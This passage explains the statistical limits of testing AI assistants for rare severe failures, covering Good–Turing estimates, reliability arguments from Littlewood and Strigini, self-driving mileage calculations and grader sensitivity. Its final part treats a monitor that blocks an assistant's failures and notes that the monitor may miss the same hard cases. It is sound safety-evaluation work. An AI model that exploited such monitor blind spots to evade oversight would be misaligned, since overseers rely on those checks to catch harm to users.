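Suppose 700,000 random conversations contain eight severe failures. Five involve the same mistake about drug doses, and each of the other three is the only one of its kind. The estimated overall failure rate is 8/700,000, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimated rate for unseen kinds is 3/700,000, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. If the developer completely fixed all four known kinds, more than a third of the failure rate would probably remain. The unseen-kind estimate is rough because it depends on only three conversations and on how finely the evaluator divides failures into kinds. It also has the same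 weakness as the simple count, which is that it equals zero when the test finds no failures.

Good–Turing estimation does not work for adversarial search, where each prompt depends on what the tester has already found. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and finds ten kinds of failure, each once. The formula gives a 1% chance that the next attempt will find a new kind. The tester then rewords each successful prompt until it works again. Every kind has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate falls to zero, although the tester has learned nothing about the kinds not yet found. If the tester instead avoids known kinds, the estimate is too high, because kinds that would have repeated appear only once. Even a correct estimate would apply to the tester's next attempt, not to a user's next conversation.

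### How much testing can prove

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They showed that an observer who has no useful prior knowledge and has seen a system run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years with a single system. By the same reasoning, after 20,000 clean conversations an evaluator should give an assistant a 50% chance of completing the next 20,000 without a failure and a 2% chance of completing the next million.

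Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving fleet was no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring that death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. The same precision for the running example would take about 8.6 million random conversations.

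Generating test conversations is much quicker than driving test miles, so a developer can run far larger tests than a car company. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence then depends more on the software that runs the tests and judges the results. For an assistant, these are the replay environment and the grader. If a grader detects a share r of severe failures and flags none of n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(rn). For two million ordinary conversations with none flagged, the limit for such conversations is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with a perfect grader, but 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ with one that catches a fifth of failures.

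A developer can also draw on its record with earlier models, but even a perfect record gives limited assurance. Suppose a development method has met its safety target in all n previous uses, and an observer had no prior knowledge of how often it succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successful models. They warn that this is probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones.

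Another response is to require less of any single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encourages designers to add separate safety systems. A developer could combine an assistant with a monitor that blocks severe failures. To support a limit of one in 100,000 for the whole system, the developer could show that the assistant fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations and that the monitor misses fewer than a tenth of those failures. The first claim requires about 30,000 conversations with no severe failures, and the second requires the monitor to catch 29 out of 29 planted failures. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.

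This takes far less testing than 300,000 clean conversations, but the planted failures must be as hard to detect as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the assistant fails mostly when users describe a crisis indirectly, the monitor may well miss the same conversations.
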